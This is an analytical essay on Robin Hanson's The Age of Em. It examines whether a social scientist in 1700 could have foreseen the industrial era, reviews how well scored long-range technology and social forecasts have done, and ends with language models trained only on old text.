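# Robin Hanson's Argument That the Industrial Era Could Have Been Foreseen in 1700, and the Method of The Age of Em

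## What Hanson claims and why his book needs it

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a future society in which computer emulations of human brains do nearly all the work. Hanson assumes that the technology exists and then asks what economics, sociology and other established disciplines imply about wages, cities, families and law. Many readers balk before reaching his conclusions because they think nobody can foresee how a new kind of society will work. Hanson can reply that a careful social scientist around 1700 could have foreseen key features of the industrial world, so an era's newness alone does not make it unpredictable. Whether that reply is true is a separate question from how much it would support the book if it were.

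Hanson teaches at George Mason University. Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, reports that Hanson has a doctorate in social science and master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and that he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He has long been interested in the subject. A list of his papers at the university includes "If Uploads Come First", a 1994 essay on what might happen if people learn to copy minds into computers before they find another way to build machines as intelligent as humans.

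### The em scenario

An em is a whole brain emulation, made by scanning a particular human brain, recording its cells and their connections, and building a computer model that processes signals in the same way. Hanson writes in the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters that a good enough model responds to inputs much as the original brain would, so people could talk to it and persuade it to do useful jobs. He sets aside whether an em would be conscious or would be the same person as the original.

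Most of the economics follows from an em being a computer file. An employer who needs a thousand lawyers can copy one very good lawyer a thousand times, skills and memories included. The supply of every kind of worker therefore expands until the wage falls to roughly what it costs to run an em, which is mostly hardware, energy and cooling. Hanson connects this subsistence wage to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. In a passage that his colleague Bryan Caplan quoted at Econlib, Hanson adds that enough ems must be willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they must not have banded together to avoid competing.

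Fast growth comes from the same source. Factories today can make machines quickly, but nobody can make workers quickly, and adding machines for a fixed number of workers soon stops being profitable. With ems, manufacturers could make workers quickly too. In a passage Scott Alexander quotes in a review at Slate Star Codex, Hanson estimates that machine shops and factories take one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity and value to the ones they contain. He guesses that the emulation economy, meaning the whole society in which ems do the work, would double about every month.

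He explained the cities in a talk, also titled *The Age of Em*, which the Mormon Transhumanist Association dates to 20 April 2017. Ems in the same city can meet by exchanging data, so they cause little of the traffic congestion that now limits how large cities get. They also crowd together to avoid signal delays. An em that runs 16 times faster than a human will notice delays unless the other party is within about 1,000 kilometres, and this distance shrinks in inverse proportion to speed. At a thousand times human speed, his guess for the typical em, it is about 16 kilometres. So ems live in a few very dense cities and leave most of the Earth to humans, who have all retired, mostly on their investments. The era might last a year or two by the calendar.

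### How he gets there

Hanson begins by picking one disruptive technology and stipulating its properties. Besides defining an em, he assumes that ems are opaque, meaning that people can run, stop, copy and erase them and change their speed, but do not know how to edit them or splice two together.

Then he goes through the disciplines, starting with physics and electrical engineering, moving on to economics and business, and finishing with sociology and psychology. In each he applies standard theory, meaning simple results that most specialists already accept, and he says he tries not to be creative or contrarian except in asking the question at all. When a field gets complicated, he moves on to the next one. He frankly compares this to looking for his keys under the lamppost. In a 2015 grant proposal, George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, he called the book's analysis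 mostly opportunistic and qualitative. He argued that formal models are slow and narrow, so a first look at a new topic should collect the easy results.

He combines these results into one baseline scenario, from which he or others can work out variations. It describes what happens if people make no special effort to avoid it. It assumes plenty of competition and little regulation, since supply and demand is his main tool. It covers the period after the change has settled because, he told his 2017 audience, people in the middle of a transition are anxious and don't know where they are going, which makes them harder to predict. The grant proposal gives another reason, specific to ems. A partial emulation has far less economic value than a working one, so the change would come in sudden jumps.

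Hanson's stated confidence is modest for such a detailed book. In a sentence that Alexander quotes, he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% unconditionally. If the book is worth nothing wherever its assumptions fail, dividing 10% by 30% gives the assumptions about a one in three chance of holding. This estimate is rough, since both figures are lower bounds. "Usefully informed" is also a soft standard, and it isn't obvious how anyone would score it. In *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, a reply to the political scientist on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson said that he had constructed a point prediction and that his uncertainty spreads widely around it.

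### Three eras

Hanson expects a new era because of the history of growth. He divides the human past into three eras of foraging, farming (from about 10,000 years ago) and industry (the last few hundred years). Within each era the economy grew at a roughly steady exponential rate. He estimates that it doubled about every 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. For foragers and farmers he counts people instead of output, because incomes stayed near subsistence and the economy grew with the population. Each changeover took much less time than one doubling of the era before it.

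Growth sped up by a factor of 250 at the first changeover and about 67 at the second. Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by these factors gives a doubling time of three to twelve weeks for the next era. Hanson also observes that each era contained between seven and ten doublings. In *Imagining Futures Past*, another post on Overcoming Bias, he estimates that the industrial economy has so far grown by a factor of about 800, which is between nine and ten doublings. If the pattern holds, a new era is due within a century or so.

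Hanson calls these "clearly fantastic predictions" that rest on a few data points. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* allows that the modern burst of growth could have come from continuous acceleration rather than a new growth mode, in which case a count of past jumps would be a poor guide to the next one.

Hanson uses the eras to estimate how large the next change will be, not to derive em wages or em cities. He expects the next era to differ from ours as much as ours differs from the farming and foraging eras. A sceptic can fairly ask why theory developed before such a change should still work after it.

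### The sceptics

Hanson wrote *The Age of Em* partly to disprove the view that nobody can foresee how a future technology will break social trends. People who hold this view accept that one can extend present trends, or perhaps guess which technologies will come.

Some objections to forecasting appeal to free will. In the closing chapter, *Finale*, Hanson says that a few of the more than 150 people who commented on drafts took offence at the idea of estimating social outcomes, as if it denied our ability to choose our future. His baseline partly answers this objection, because a forecast of what happens if nobody tries hard to prevent it leaves everybody free to try. He closed his 2017 talk by telling the audience to change the outcome if they didn't like it.

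A more serious objection is that social systems are inherently unpredictable. Farrell doubts that social science can make predictions of this kind, and Hanson replied by distinguishing weather from climate. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day months ahead, but one can predict how a lasting change in conditions, such as carbon emissions, will shift the distribution of weather far into the future. Hanson wants to forecast the social equivalent of climate. The distinction is good, but it doesn't settle whether social science has anything as dependable as the physics behind climate forecasts.

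Many readers think it doesn't, and Hanson suspects that this explains much of the resistance. A post on Overcoming Bias opens with the remark that many critics of the book are critics of social science, who will accept guesses about the future from physics or computer science but not from sociology. Hanson said in the talk that when he was a physics student, people told him that social scientists made it all up.

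The last group accepts that social science works for creatures like us but denies that it can work for much smarter ones, as ems would be in some ways. Hanson replies that, if so, social scientists should already be worse at predicting smart people than other people, which seems incorrect to him. This reply gives some support to predictions about ems, since he expects nearly all of their minds to be close to the range of human variation, but it would give very little support to predictions about minds of some other design.

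These replies are analogies and quick counterexamples. Hanson's argument would be stronger with a detailed example of a past change of era that somebody could have reasoned out beforehand and whose outcome we know. The most recent change of era was from farming to industry.

### The 1700 test

This report uses "the 1700 test" for the question of whether a careful social scientist around 1700 could have foreseen key features of the industrial era. The wording is a reconstruction. In the book's introduction, Hanson mentions 1700 only to say that most humans were born before then. A forecaster in 1700 does not appear in the opening chapters, the passage on forecasting that Alexander quotes, the replies to Caplan and Farrell, or the 2017 talk. Hanson has written a great deal on the subject and may well have put it that way elsewhere.

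Hanson comes closest to this in his 2016 reply to Caplan, *Caplan on Age of Em*. Caplan had called monthly doubling fantastic because zoning, regulation and scarce resources would choke off growth long before then. Hanson answered that one could have argued the same way against the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, both of which happened. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that a sceptic in 1700 would have been wrong, and a forecaster in 1700 might have been wrong too.

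The talk describes a farmer a thousand years ago who is told that industry will take over and can either despair or prepare his grandchildren for it. The farmer does not work this out himself. Hanson gives the general principle in the forecasting passage, where he concludes from several successful forecasts that one can "use basic theory to anticipate key elements of distant future environments", including social ones.

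Put together, these texts support an argument of roughly this form:

1. The change from farming to industry was about as large a break as the one Hanson expects next.
2. A careful observer around 1700 knew, or could have worked out, some simple general truths about how people respond to prices, wealth, crowding and the like.
3. From those truths and a description of the key industrial technologies, that observer could have derived key features of industrial society.
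4. So a break of this size does not by itself put the social consequences of a technology beyond the reach of theory.
5. Standard theory today is at least as good as anything an observer had in 1700, and the description of an em is at least as good a starting point as the description of industrial technology in premise 3.
6. So a careful social scientist today can derive key features of an emulation economy from the assumption that ems exist.

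The first four lines serve as a counterexample to the sceptic's "never", which a single case is enough to refute. The step from there to line 6 is an argument by analogy, only as strong as premise 5, which Caplan would dispute. He wrote at Econlib (2016) that simple standard theories cannot even get started, because none of them predicts which people would be copied. Premise 3 is also hard to judge, because it is about what somebody could have derived, and everyone who judges it already knows the answer. That exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was.

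"Foreseen" could also mean three different things. Someone in 1700 might have predicted that industry would arrive as a new way of producing things and displace farming. They might also have predicted when. Or someone given a description of the key technologies might have worked out the social consequences, such as where people would live, who would employ them, and how many children they would have. They could do this without knowing whether or when industry would arrive, just as a person can know which villages would flood if a dam burst without knowing whether or when it will.

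Hanson's method only requires him to derive what would follow from a stated change. The result is a conditional forecast, which doesn't cover whether or when the change will happen. He told Caplan that the book is mainly about what happens once the obstacles to faster growth are gone, and in the talk he separates guessing when a technology will arrive from asking how it would change everything else. He does also guess that ems will be the first robots able to replace human workers wholesale, within roughly a century. If he is wrong about that, far fewer people will have a reason to read the book, but it won't affect whether his derivation of em wages from cheap copying is sound.

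Much historical evidence therefore has little bearing on premise 3. Finding that nobody in 1700 expected an industrial revolution would count against the claim that its arrival and date were foreseeable, but would hardly weaken premise 3. Finding someone who predicted it by luck would not help Hanson either, unless that person had also worked out what life would be like afterwards.

The narrower claim is easier to defend, but much then depends on what the observer is told. Someone in 1700 who knew only that coal-burning engines would do the work of horses and watermills would still have to derive the factory, the big city and the small family, whereas a description of the factory town would give away half of the answer. Besides the machine itself, Hanson stipulates opacity, strong competition, light regulation and no concerted effort to stop it. A fair test would give the observer of 1700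 about as much information: the machines and a market that governments mostly leave alone. The observer would then have to predict industrial society once people had got used to it, perhaps in 1900, rather than the upheaval on the way there.

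## Could a social scientist in 1700 have foreseen the industrial era?

Several people foresaw the machines of the industrial era. In *New Atlantis* (1627), Francis Bacon imagined an island with a state research institute whose members had built submarines and made some progress towards flight. The institute was also a good guess about society, since governments and firms later paid for organised research. Otherwise, the islanders live much like Bacon's contemporaries, though more piously. They hold a feast for any man with thirty living descendants over the age of three, whereas families in the industrial era became smaller.

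The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens got closer to an actual engine. Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XXII* (1950) includes papers from 1673 on a cylinder in which a small charge of gunpowder drives out most of the air, so that the atmosphere pushes a piston down and the piston pulls a rope. He calculated from small trials that a pound of powder could lift 3,000 pounds thirty feet. He thought the engine could do most jobs that men or animals did, and would cost nothing while idle, but he wrote nothing about what would happen to the men who did those jobs. He suggested using it to lift stones, pump fountains, drive mills where there was no room for horses, and power new vehicles on land, on water and perhaps in the air.

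Denis Papin, who had worked under Huygens, replaced the gunpowder with steam. In a 1690 paper that appears in French in Hachette's *Histoire des machines à vapeur* (1830), Papin proposed using steam to drain mines, throw iron balls and move ships against the wind. He also compared the costs of engines and rowers, using sound economic reasoning about replacing labour with machines. He argued that an engine weighs less and burns fuel only when it works, whereas rowers must be fed even in port, and captains can't always find enough of them.

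Novelists did no better. Futility Closet's *A Look Ahead* (2012) describes a 1763 book by an anonymous Londoner, set between 1900 and 1925, in which the King of England personally leads his army against the Russians outside Vienna. In "Imagining Futures Past", at Overcoming Bias, Hanson illustrates this kind of mistake with imagined farming-era authors who extend their own trends for ten thousand years. They predict farms on the seas and in the skies, with incomes still at subsistence and towns and firms still small. A reader objected that people before industry had little idea of progress and would not have set an advanced society in the future. The anonymous Londoner did set a story in the future, though, and it resembled the author's own era, much as Hanson would expect.

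Huygens and Papin were describing engines, though, so their silence about society is weak evidence of what a social scientist could have worked out. England had a couple of people who were nearly social scientists.

### Petty and King

Sir William Petty, a physician and surveyor who practised what he called political arithmetic, estimated in *Essays on Mankind and Political Arithmetic* that London had about 670,000 people in 1682 and was doubling every 40 years. He calculated the population mainly by multiplying yearly burials by thirty. He estimated that England and Wales had 7.4 million people, doubling every 360 years. He got the 360 by simple division; with compounding, his growth rate gives 250. At his doubling rates, London would have 10.7 million of the country's 10.9 million people by 1840, leaving hardly anyone to grow food. He concluded that the city must stop growing before then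 and would peak around 1800 at about 5.4 million.

Gregory King, a herald by profession, was more careful. University of York's *Gregory King* dates his manuscript to 1696 and notes that he seems to have had access to confidential government information. His friend Charles Davenant published some of the results in 1699. King put England and Wales at 5.5 million in 1700 and expected growth of about 9,000 people a year. The first British census came in 1801, so their figures can go beside real ones (in millions):

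| | Petty | King | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, about 1800 | 5.4 | – | 1.0 |
| England and Wales, about 1800 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| England and Wales, about 1840 | 10.9 | – | 15.9 |
| England and Wales, about 1900 | – | 7.4 | 32.5 |

Petty's forecast of the national population in 1800 was close only because two errors offset each other. He started about a third too high and then had the population growing too slowly. King got the population of his own time about right, but he expected 11 million people in 2300, and the country passed that number before 1821. His forecast was too low partly because he subtracted more than half of the natural increase for plague, war, losses at sea and emigration, and plague never came back. But even without those deductions, his numbers give just under 8 million in 1800.

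People at the time could not agree on present conditions either. In the 1720s, Defoe guessed in *Extracts from Daniel Defoe's Account of London* that London held at least 1.5 million people, more than double the actual population.

One passage in Petty's essay is much closer to what Hanson does than the famous projections are. Petty asked what would follow if London were seven times bigger, with 4.69 million people, or seven times smaller. He called these "two extravagant contrary suppositions" and worked through defence, religion, justice, taxes, trade, manufacturing and disease under each. In the huge city, he argued, manufactures would "beget one another" and split into simple tasks, as when one man makes a watch's wheels, another the spring, another the dial and another the case. This was nearly a century before Adam Smith's pin factory. Petty also checked that farmland within 35 miles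 could feed the city, and he saw no difficulty in supplying coal. His main worry was plague, which killed about a fifth of Londoners every twenty years. In a city of two million, each outbreak would wipe out twenty years of national growth.

This is a conditional forecast by a social scientist of roughly the right date, and a lot of it is good.

### Why the economists expected a ceiling

Economists after Petty knew much more but still did not foresee the industrial era. In 1776 Smith expected merchants, farmers and craftsmen to get richer at a moderate pace through specialisation and trade, up to a limit set by the country's soil and situation. But national income rose almost sevenfold in the eighty years after 1780. According to Mother Jones' *Yes, Luddites Were Wrong. So Was Thomas Malthus* (2013), Malthus expected extra food to feed extra children and leave wages where they were. In 1817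 David Ricardo expected landlords to take most of the gains, because a growing population would have to farm worse soil and pay more for the good soil. Instead, rent's share of national income fell from about 17% in 1801 to about 8% in 1861.

McCloskey (2009), in *Bourgeois Dignity and Liberty*, notes that the classical economists did not recognise that Britain was starting on a sixteenfold rise. Mokyr (2018) estimates that a stationary state describes the long-run economy well for about 97% of recorded history, so it was sensible for the classical economists to forecast a limit to growth.

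The historian E. A. Wrigley attributed the ceiling to land. Before coal, nearly everything people used had grown on land, including food, fodder for horses, wool, timber and firewood, and even iron was made with charcoal. Every trade that expanded therefore competed with the others for the same acres. Wrigley argued that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo described this economy correctly, but that coal then supplied heat without taking up fields. Petty had already reasoned this way in *Political Arithmetick*, where he attributed England's growing wealth to its colonies, drained fens and better pasture. The engine Papin described would not have escaped the limit, because he planned to fuel it with wood.

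AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that a very crude analysis puts the industrial revolution almost exactly on a long-run trend of accelerating growth, but nobody in 1700 had the data to foresee the acceleration from that trend. Petty reconstructed world population from Scripture, starting with eight people leaving the Ark, and his table shows growth slowing after the Flood, with the doubling time lengthening from 10 years to 1,200.

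All of this counts against the claim that someone could have foreseen the arrival of industry, but Hanson's method does not require foreseeing it. Ricardo is a harder case for Hanson, because he lived among steam engines and still wrongly predicted how income would be distributed. Ricardo's best defense is that he said cheap imported grain would hold rents down, and Britain later imported plenty of it.

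### Handing over the machines

If someone in 1700 had known about the coal-burning engines and the lightly governed markets, and that output would double every 15 years, what could they have derived?

A social scientist in 1700 who was given a description of engines could easily have predicted bigger cities. Petty had already argued that people gain from living in large groups, and engines that pull vehicles widen the area of farmland that can feed a city. By 1851 about half the people of England and Wales lived in towns. The forecaster would probably have gone wrong on health. By King's figures, London had 2,000 more deaths than births a year and needed 5,000 newcomers a year to keep growing, which was more than half the national population increase. A careful person would have concluded that disease limits how urban a country can get. Sewers and clean water later removed that limit, but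 the forecaster couldn't have inferred sewers from a description of an engine.

**Specialisation.** This is the easiest one. Petty had the watch, and cheap transport gives each specialist more customers.

Papin calculated that a cylinder one foot wide gives about 2,000 pounds of force and a cylinder two feet wide gives 8,000. If one large engine is cheaper than many small ones, workers have to come to the engine, so a forecaster could predict factories. This reasoning wouldn't lead them to predict a railway company with thousands of employees and layers of salaried managers. Specialisation alone wouldn't either, since Petty's other example was a street of independent craftsmen who all followed the same trade.

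English families shrank from about five children in the 1870s to about two by the 1930s, while incomes rose. Malthus's theory predicts that richer workers would marry earlier and raise more children. King's tables contain a hint of the decline. He put the number of children per marriage at 4.8 in villages, 4.5 in towns and 4.0 in London, and his explanations for the difference included luxury, coal smoke and "a greater intentness on business". A forecaster who expected everyone to move to the city could have predicted smaller families, although only about 14% smaller if the whole country came to match London. King himself drew nearly the opposite conclusion. London had a larger share of people of marrying age, so it had more births per head than the villages, and he counted the towns as more prolific than the country.

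**Values.** Petty thought a giant London would bring religious uniformity, with one approved sermon read every week in 910 chapels. Industrial cities instead filled up with competing sects and people who didn't go to church at all. In the exchange at Econlib, Hanson defends a claim about the values of poor and rich societies by citing studies that find strong correlations between nations' wealth and their culture. That is better evidence than anyone had in 1700, when there were no industrial nations to study.

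### Wages

A hypothetical calculation illustrates how wages could grow. Output that doubles every 15 years grows about 4.6% a year. American Heritage's *Brave New Crowded World* reprints Benjamin Franklin's eighteenth-century estimate that the number of English colonists in North America was doubling every 25 years, or growing about 2.8% a year, with little help from immigration. If population grew at that very high rate, income per head would still rise about 1.8% a year and be more than six times higher after a century.

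This argument has the advantage of needing no theory of family size, because people can get richer even while having children as fast as the colonists did. The forecaster does need a reason why workers share in the gains, since Ricardo argued that the gains would go to landlords. A plausible reason is the shortage of workers, which ems would end. Machines can be made faster than workers, so employers have to compete for workers.

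But the result depends heavily on the 15 years. *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* quotes the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who describes a "gradual acceleration" instead of a sudden take-off. By Crafts and Knick Harley's estimates, British output grew roughly 1.5% a year between 1770 and 1830 and population roughly 1.2%, which left about 0.3% for income per head. At that rate, income per head takes more than two centuries to double. If population had instead grown at the colonists' 2.8%, it would have outpaced output, as in Malthus's theory, and income per head would have fallen by 1.3% a year, halving in a little over fifty years.

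McCloskey finds the slow estimates for the eighteenth century unbelievable, but the argument fails even with faster ones. A sevenfold rise in eighty years is 2.4% a year, still less than 2.8%. Hanson's 800-fold growth over three hundred years averages 2.2% a year. The 15-year doubling is the pace of the mature industrial economy. A forecaster who expected average growth throughout the era could not have derived rising wages without knowing something about births.

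Britain's population grew only about 1.4% a year in the eighty years after 1780, slowly enough for incomes to rise. To foresee this, a forecaster would have had to know that people would have fewer children than their incomes allowed. By King's figures, the English population of 1700 was growing by less than 0.2% a year, but a follower of Malthus would say that people were too poor to increase faster. Bill Woolsey, a commenter at Econlib, gives the modern reply that the Malthusian mechanism depends on sexual desire and stops working once people have birth control. That is a good reply, but a forecaster could not have inferred it from a coal-burning engine.

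The result also depends on the maximum rate of population growth one assumes. Petty believed that 600 people could have 75 births a year against 15 burials and so double in ten years, which is about 7% a year. If population could grow that fast, even output doubling every 15 years would not guarantee that anyone gets richer.

### Who picks the features, and which theory?

Hindsight bias affects both the choice of features above and their derivations. Someone who knows how industry turned out chose the features, and such a person can easily remember the big cities and call them key while forgetting features that theory could not have predicted. Similarly, a modern reader of King's tables goes straight to the falling number of children per marriage because that column matches what later happened.

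The best reply is to use a list made for another purpose. Caplan made one in *Want to Bet?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), while arguing with the economic historian Gregory Clark about population. He wrote that in the last two centuries population, income per head, technology, science, literacy, culture, democracy, lifespan and international trade had exploded, while slavery, monarchy and death from infectious disease had withered away.

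The forecaster is given the technology, which leaves eleven features to predict. By a rough count, the forecaster gets income, population and trade right, and has a decent argument for literacy and science. The forecaster probably gets the direction of change wrong for lifespan and infectious disease, given what Petty and King knew about cities. Theory gives little help with democracy, monarchy or culture. The forecast for slavery could go either way, since engines replace some forced labour, but cheap spinning also raised demand for the cotton that slaves grew. Three to five out of eleven is a lot better than nothing, and income and population are important ones to get right, but this is far from a full description of the society.

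A list doesn't remove the bias in the derivations. That would require forecasters who really don't know the answer, and language models trained only on old texts might eventually serve as such forecasters.

The answer also depends on which theory the forecaster may use. In 1700 there was little beyond Petty's political arithmetic and some writing on trade and money. Modern theory is far better, but economists and sociologists built a good part of it by studying industrial societies. Using it to "foresee" industry is circular, like predicting last year's election with a model fitted to last year's results. Simply giving the forecaster the 15-year doubling has the same problem.

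Modern theory doesn't always give one answer, either. In *Sure, I Can Make a Bet* (Cato Unbound, 2011), part of the same debate, Clark considered how population growth affects innovation and found "too many theoretical possibilities to make theory much use".

Hanson's best reply to the circularity is that some theory doesn't depend on industrial data. Division of labour, the cost of moving food, the savings from one large engine and the arithmetic of compound growth were available in 1700 or could have been worked out by reasoning, and Petty did work some of them out. So the forecaster should be allowed only these ideas. They are enough to predict big cities, fine specialisation and the factory, and also rising wages if someone supplies the later growth rate and a realistic limit on births. They don't predict small families or industrial values, because the theories that do came from observing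 industrial people.

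## How well long-range forecasts have done when scored

Hanson's forecaster of 1700 is imaginary, but he also cites real forecasts. He lists five successes in a passage that Alexander quotes at Slate Star Codex: cost trends for batteries and solar cells, about a thousand dated technology forecasts, a 1967 book called *The Year 2000*, an article from 1900, and the hypertext project Xanadu.

Alexander thinks Hanson overstates the case. He objects that, apart from the 1900 article, these forecasts look only 10 to 30 years ahead, and most are simple numbers rather than descriptions of a society. Hanson replied to the review in *Alexander on Age of Em*, at Overcoming Bias, but did not address this objection. He wrote that Alexander accepts nearly all of the book's main claims, and then argued about whether the em world would be good.

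### Costs and dates

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors and beer, over spans of 10 to 39 years. They fitted several formulas to the data up to a given year and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law, in which the cost per unit of a given technology falls by the same percentage each time the total number made doubles, did best. Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year, did nearly as well, because production usually grew exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

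The errors grow quickly, though. From data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five. In their model, the square root of the logarithmic error rises in a straight line with time. Extending the solar line to a century, far beyond any data, gives an error factor in the billions. They also included only technologies whose unit of output stayed the same throughout. That is sensible for fitting curves, but it excludes cases where one kind of thing replaced another, which are common in a change of era.

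Steven Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), as Hanson describes their work, compared the forecast dates of a thousand technology milestones with the actual dates. Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead were significantly more accurate than random, and this held separately for many forecasting methods. The milestones tended to arrive a few years earlier than forecast, and some forecasters didn't know that the milestones they were forecasting had already happened.

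*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon affected accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Early and late misses were equally common, so the tendency to arrive early that Hanson mentions may depend on the sample. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 extension for the US Defense Department that also found that method and horizon mattered most.

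Beating a random guess is a low bar, so Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, reported actual success rates for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. Mullins, who had worked on the earlier studies, checked 435 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast succeeded if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, so one made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 35% succeeded. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those from expert opinion 16%. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did about as well as ten-year ones, which slightly supports Hanson's case, although the allowed window also widens with the horizon.

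### A list of inventions from 1967

In *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute think tank listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% were judged accurate, meaning their average rating was "Okay" or better. Forecasts of business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes scored well, while those of human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives scored poorly.

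Hanson reports that 80% of the forecasts about computing and communication were correct, compared with 50% for other technology. Albright's summary gives the same 80% but puts every other field at 50% *or less*. The overall figure is about 45% with computing included, so the other fields must average below 45%.

Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, finds it hard to tell how good even the 45% is. Nobody in 1967 polled other experts on the same hundred items, so we have no baseline for how obvious they were. Some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", are too vague to score with confidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. If they meant that this many would come true, they were hugely overconfident. Mullins applied a stricter test to 32 forecasts from the book, and 12 passed.

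Computing probably did so well because its trends continued. The economist John Kay reviewed the same forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) and thought that anyone extending the trends of 1966 in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more change than occurred. Electronics was the exception. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, an audit of the breakthroughs picked by MIT's *Technology Review*, judged those forecasts poor and suggested looking instead at technologies that build on rapidly improving electronic components.

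This is a problem for Hanson's use of the evidence. The sceptics he is answering doubt that anyone can work out how a new technology will change society, and a solar cost curve or a correct date for satellite television is weak evidence that anyone can.

Kahn and Wiener also described whole societies, in what they called surprise-free projections. They warned that such a projection might be more likely than any of 999 alternatives and still have a probability far below one in a hundred. Hanson's baseline scenario is similar in this respect. Muehlhauser points out that such projections aren't necessarily bad forecasts just because they didn't come true, though a close match with what happened would be some evidence for the method.

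### Forecasts of society

In Mullins's audit, social forecasts about population succeeded 41% of the time and those about the economy 18%, compared with 37% for technology forecasts. Population is fairly predictable over a few decades because many of the people are already alive, but over two centuries King's projection was too low by a factor of more than four. The economic forecasts may have done worse partly because they relied heavily on scenarios, a weaker method.

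Almost none of this evidence tests conditional forecasts. Mullins excluded eight forecasts that were causal or used vague words like "perhaps", though Hanson's forecasts are much closer to causal forecasts than to predictions of dates. The record on dates, whether good or poor, is therefore weak evidence about how reliable his forecasts are.

In the article from 1900, the engineer John Watkins did try to describe social life a century ahead, and Hanson says he did a good job on many basic features of society. Alexander went through the 28 predictions and judged only eight even somewhat correct. One of the eight is that Americans would be two inches taller thanks to better medicine, although Watkins put life expectancy at fifty in the same sentence. He also expected strawberries as large as apples, the extinction of all animals and insects, and cities with no traffic at street level. Alexander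 writes that where Watkins was right, he was generally listing a device slightly beyond what already existed. A more generous reader might count twelve, but the article would still be an odd choice as an example of successful forecasting.

Watkins thought English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Alexander sees the same reasoning in Hanson's assumption that competition will push ems towards the best institutions. Hanson could fairly reply that firms, unlike alphabets, go bankrupt, but many institutions face little risk of that.

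Xanadu is the example closest to Hanson's method. He worked on the project from 1984 to 1993, and he says its participants correctly anticipated many key aspects of the World Wide Web. Their thinking was a kind of conditional forecast, since they were considering how people would use a technology that hardly anyone had yet. But unlike a list printed in 1967, this is an insider's recollection and is open to hindsight bias. The Web is also a much smaller change than the shift from farming to industry.

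Accuracy scores depend heavily on who does the scoring. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy for his predictions, but when the software engineer Dan Luu checked the list behind that claim, he got 7%. On the blog Hinesight, a futurist reports that he and his colleagues scored about 67% by their own count. Luu took his main sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing winners or losers himself. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, while several others' predictions were too vague to score.

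One of them, Jacque Fresco, argued in a 1969 book that one could predict a future society by knowing what its people would value and working out the rest. He assumed they would share his own values and apply the scientific method to everything. Luu found no accurate predictions among Fresco's predictions that have come due. He concludes that bad forecasters apply a few big ideas to every subject, while good ones know their subject deeply and learn from their errors. He admits that picking the good ones from memory could bias the comparison. Hanson has traits of both groups, since he applies supply and demand nearly everywhere but knows economics well.

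Muehlhauser formed a similar impression from reading many old predictions. In *Futurism's Track Record* he writes that futurists are fairly good at predicting what will be technically feasible but show little ability to predict long-term social consequences. A commenter there gives the example of airships. Many writers correctly expected them, but nearly all were wrong about how they would change war and travel, because the consequences depended on details like the strength of the frame and the drag of the wind. If this is typical, it should worry Hanson more than any missed date, because he too is predicting the social consequences of a machine that nobody has built.

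### Forecasters who don't know the answer

Researchers have recently begun training language models only on text from before a chosen date, which might one day make it possible to test, without hindsight, what could have been foreseen in 1700. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. The researchers gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how badly it predicted the wording. Its prediction error rose for events after 1930, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is a crude measure of foresight, since new names and words are also hard to predict.

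People have also asked talkie about the future. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026*, it described a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. The anonymous Londoner of 1763 made the same mistake of expecting the future to resemble the present. Talkie's answers also cast doubt on a second world war. This is a bit awkward, because Levine and colleagues found that later text had leaked into its training data, giving the model some knowledge of that war and of the United Nations.

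Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a model called TypewriterLM and tested it alongside several others. They asked each model about historical events and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some real information. These are the results for events before each model's cutoff:

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters (billions) | Correct answers |
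|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 5.6% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 0.0% |

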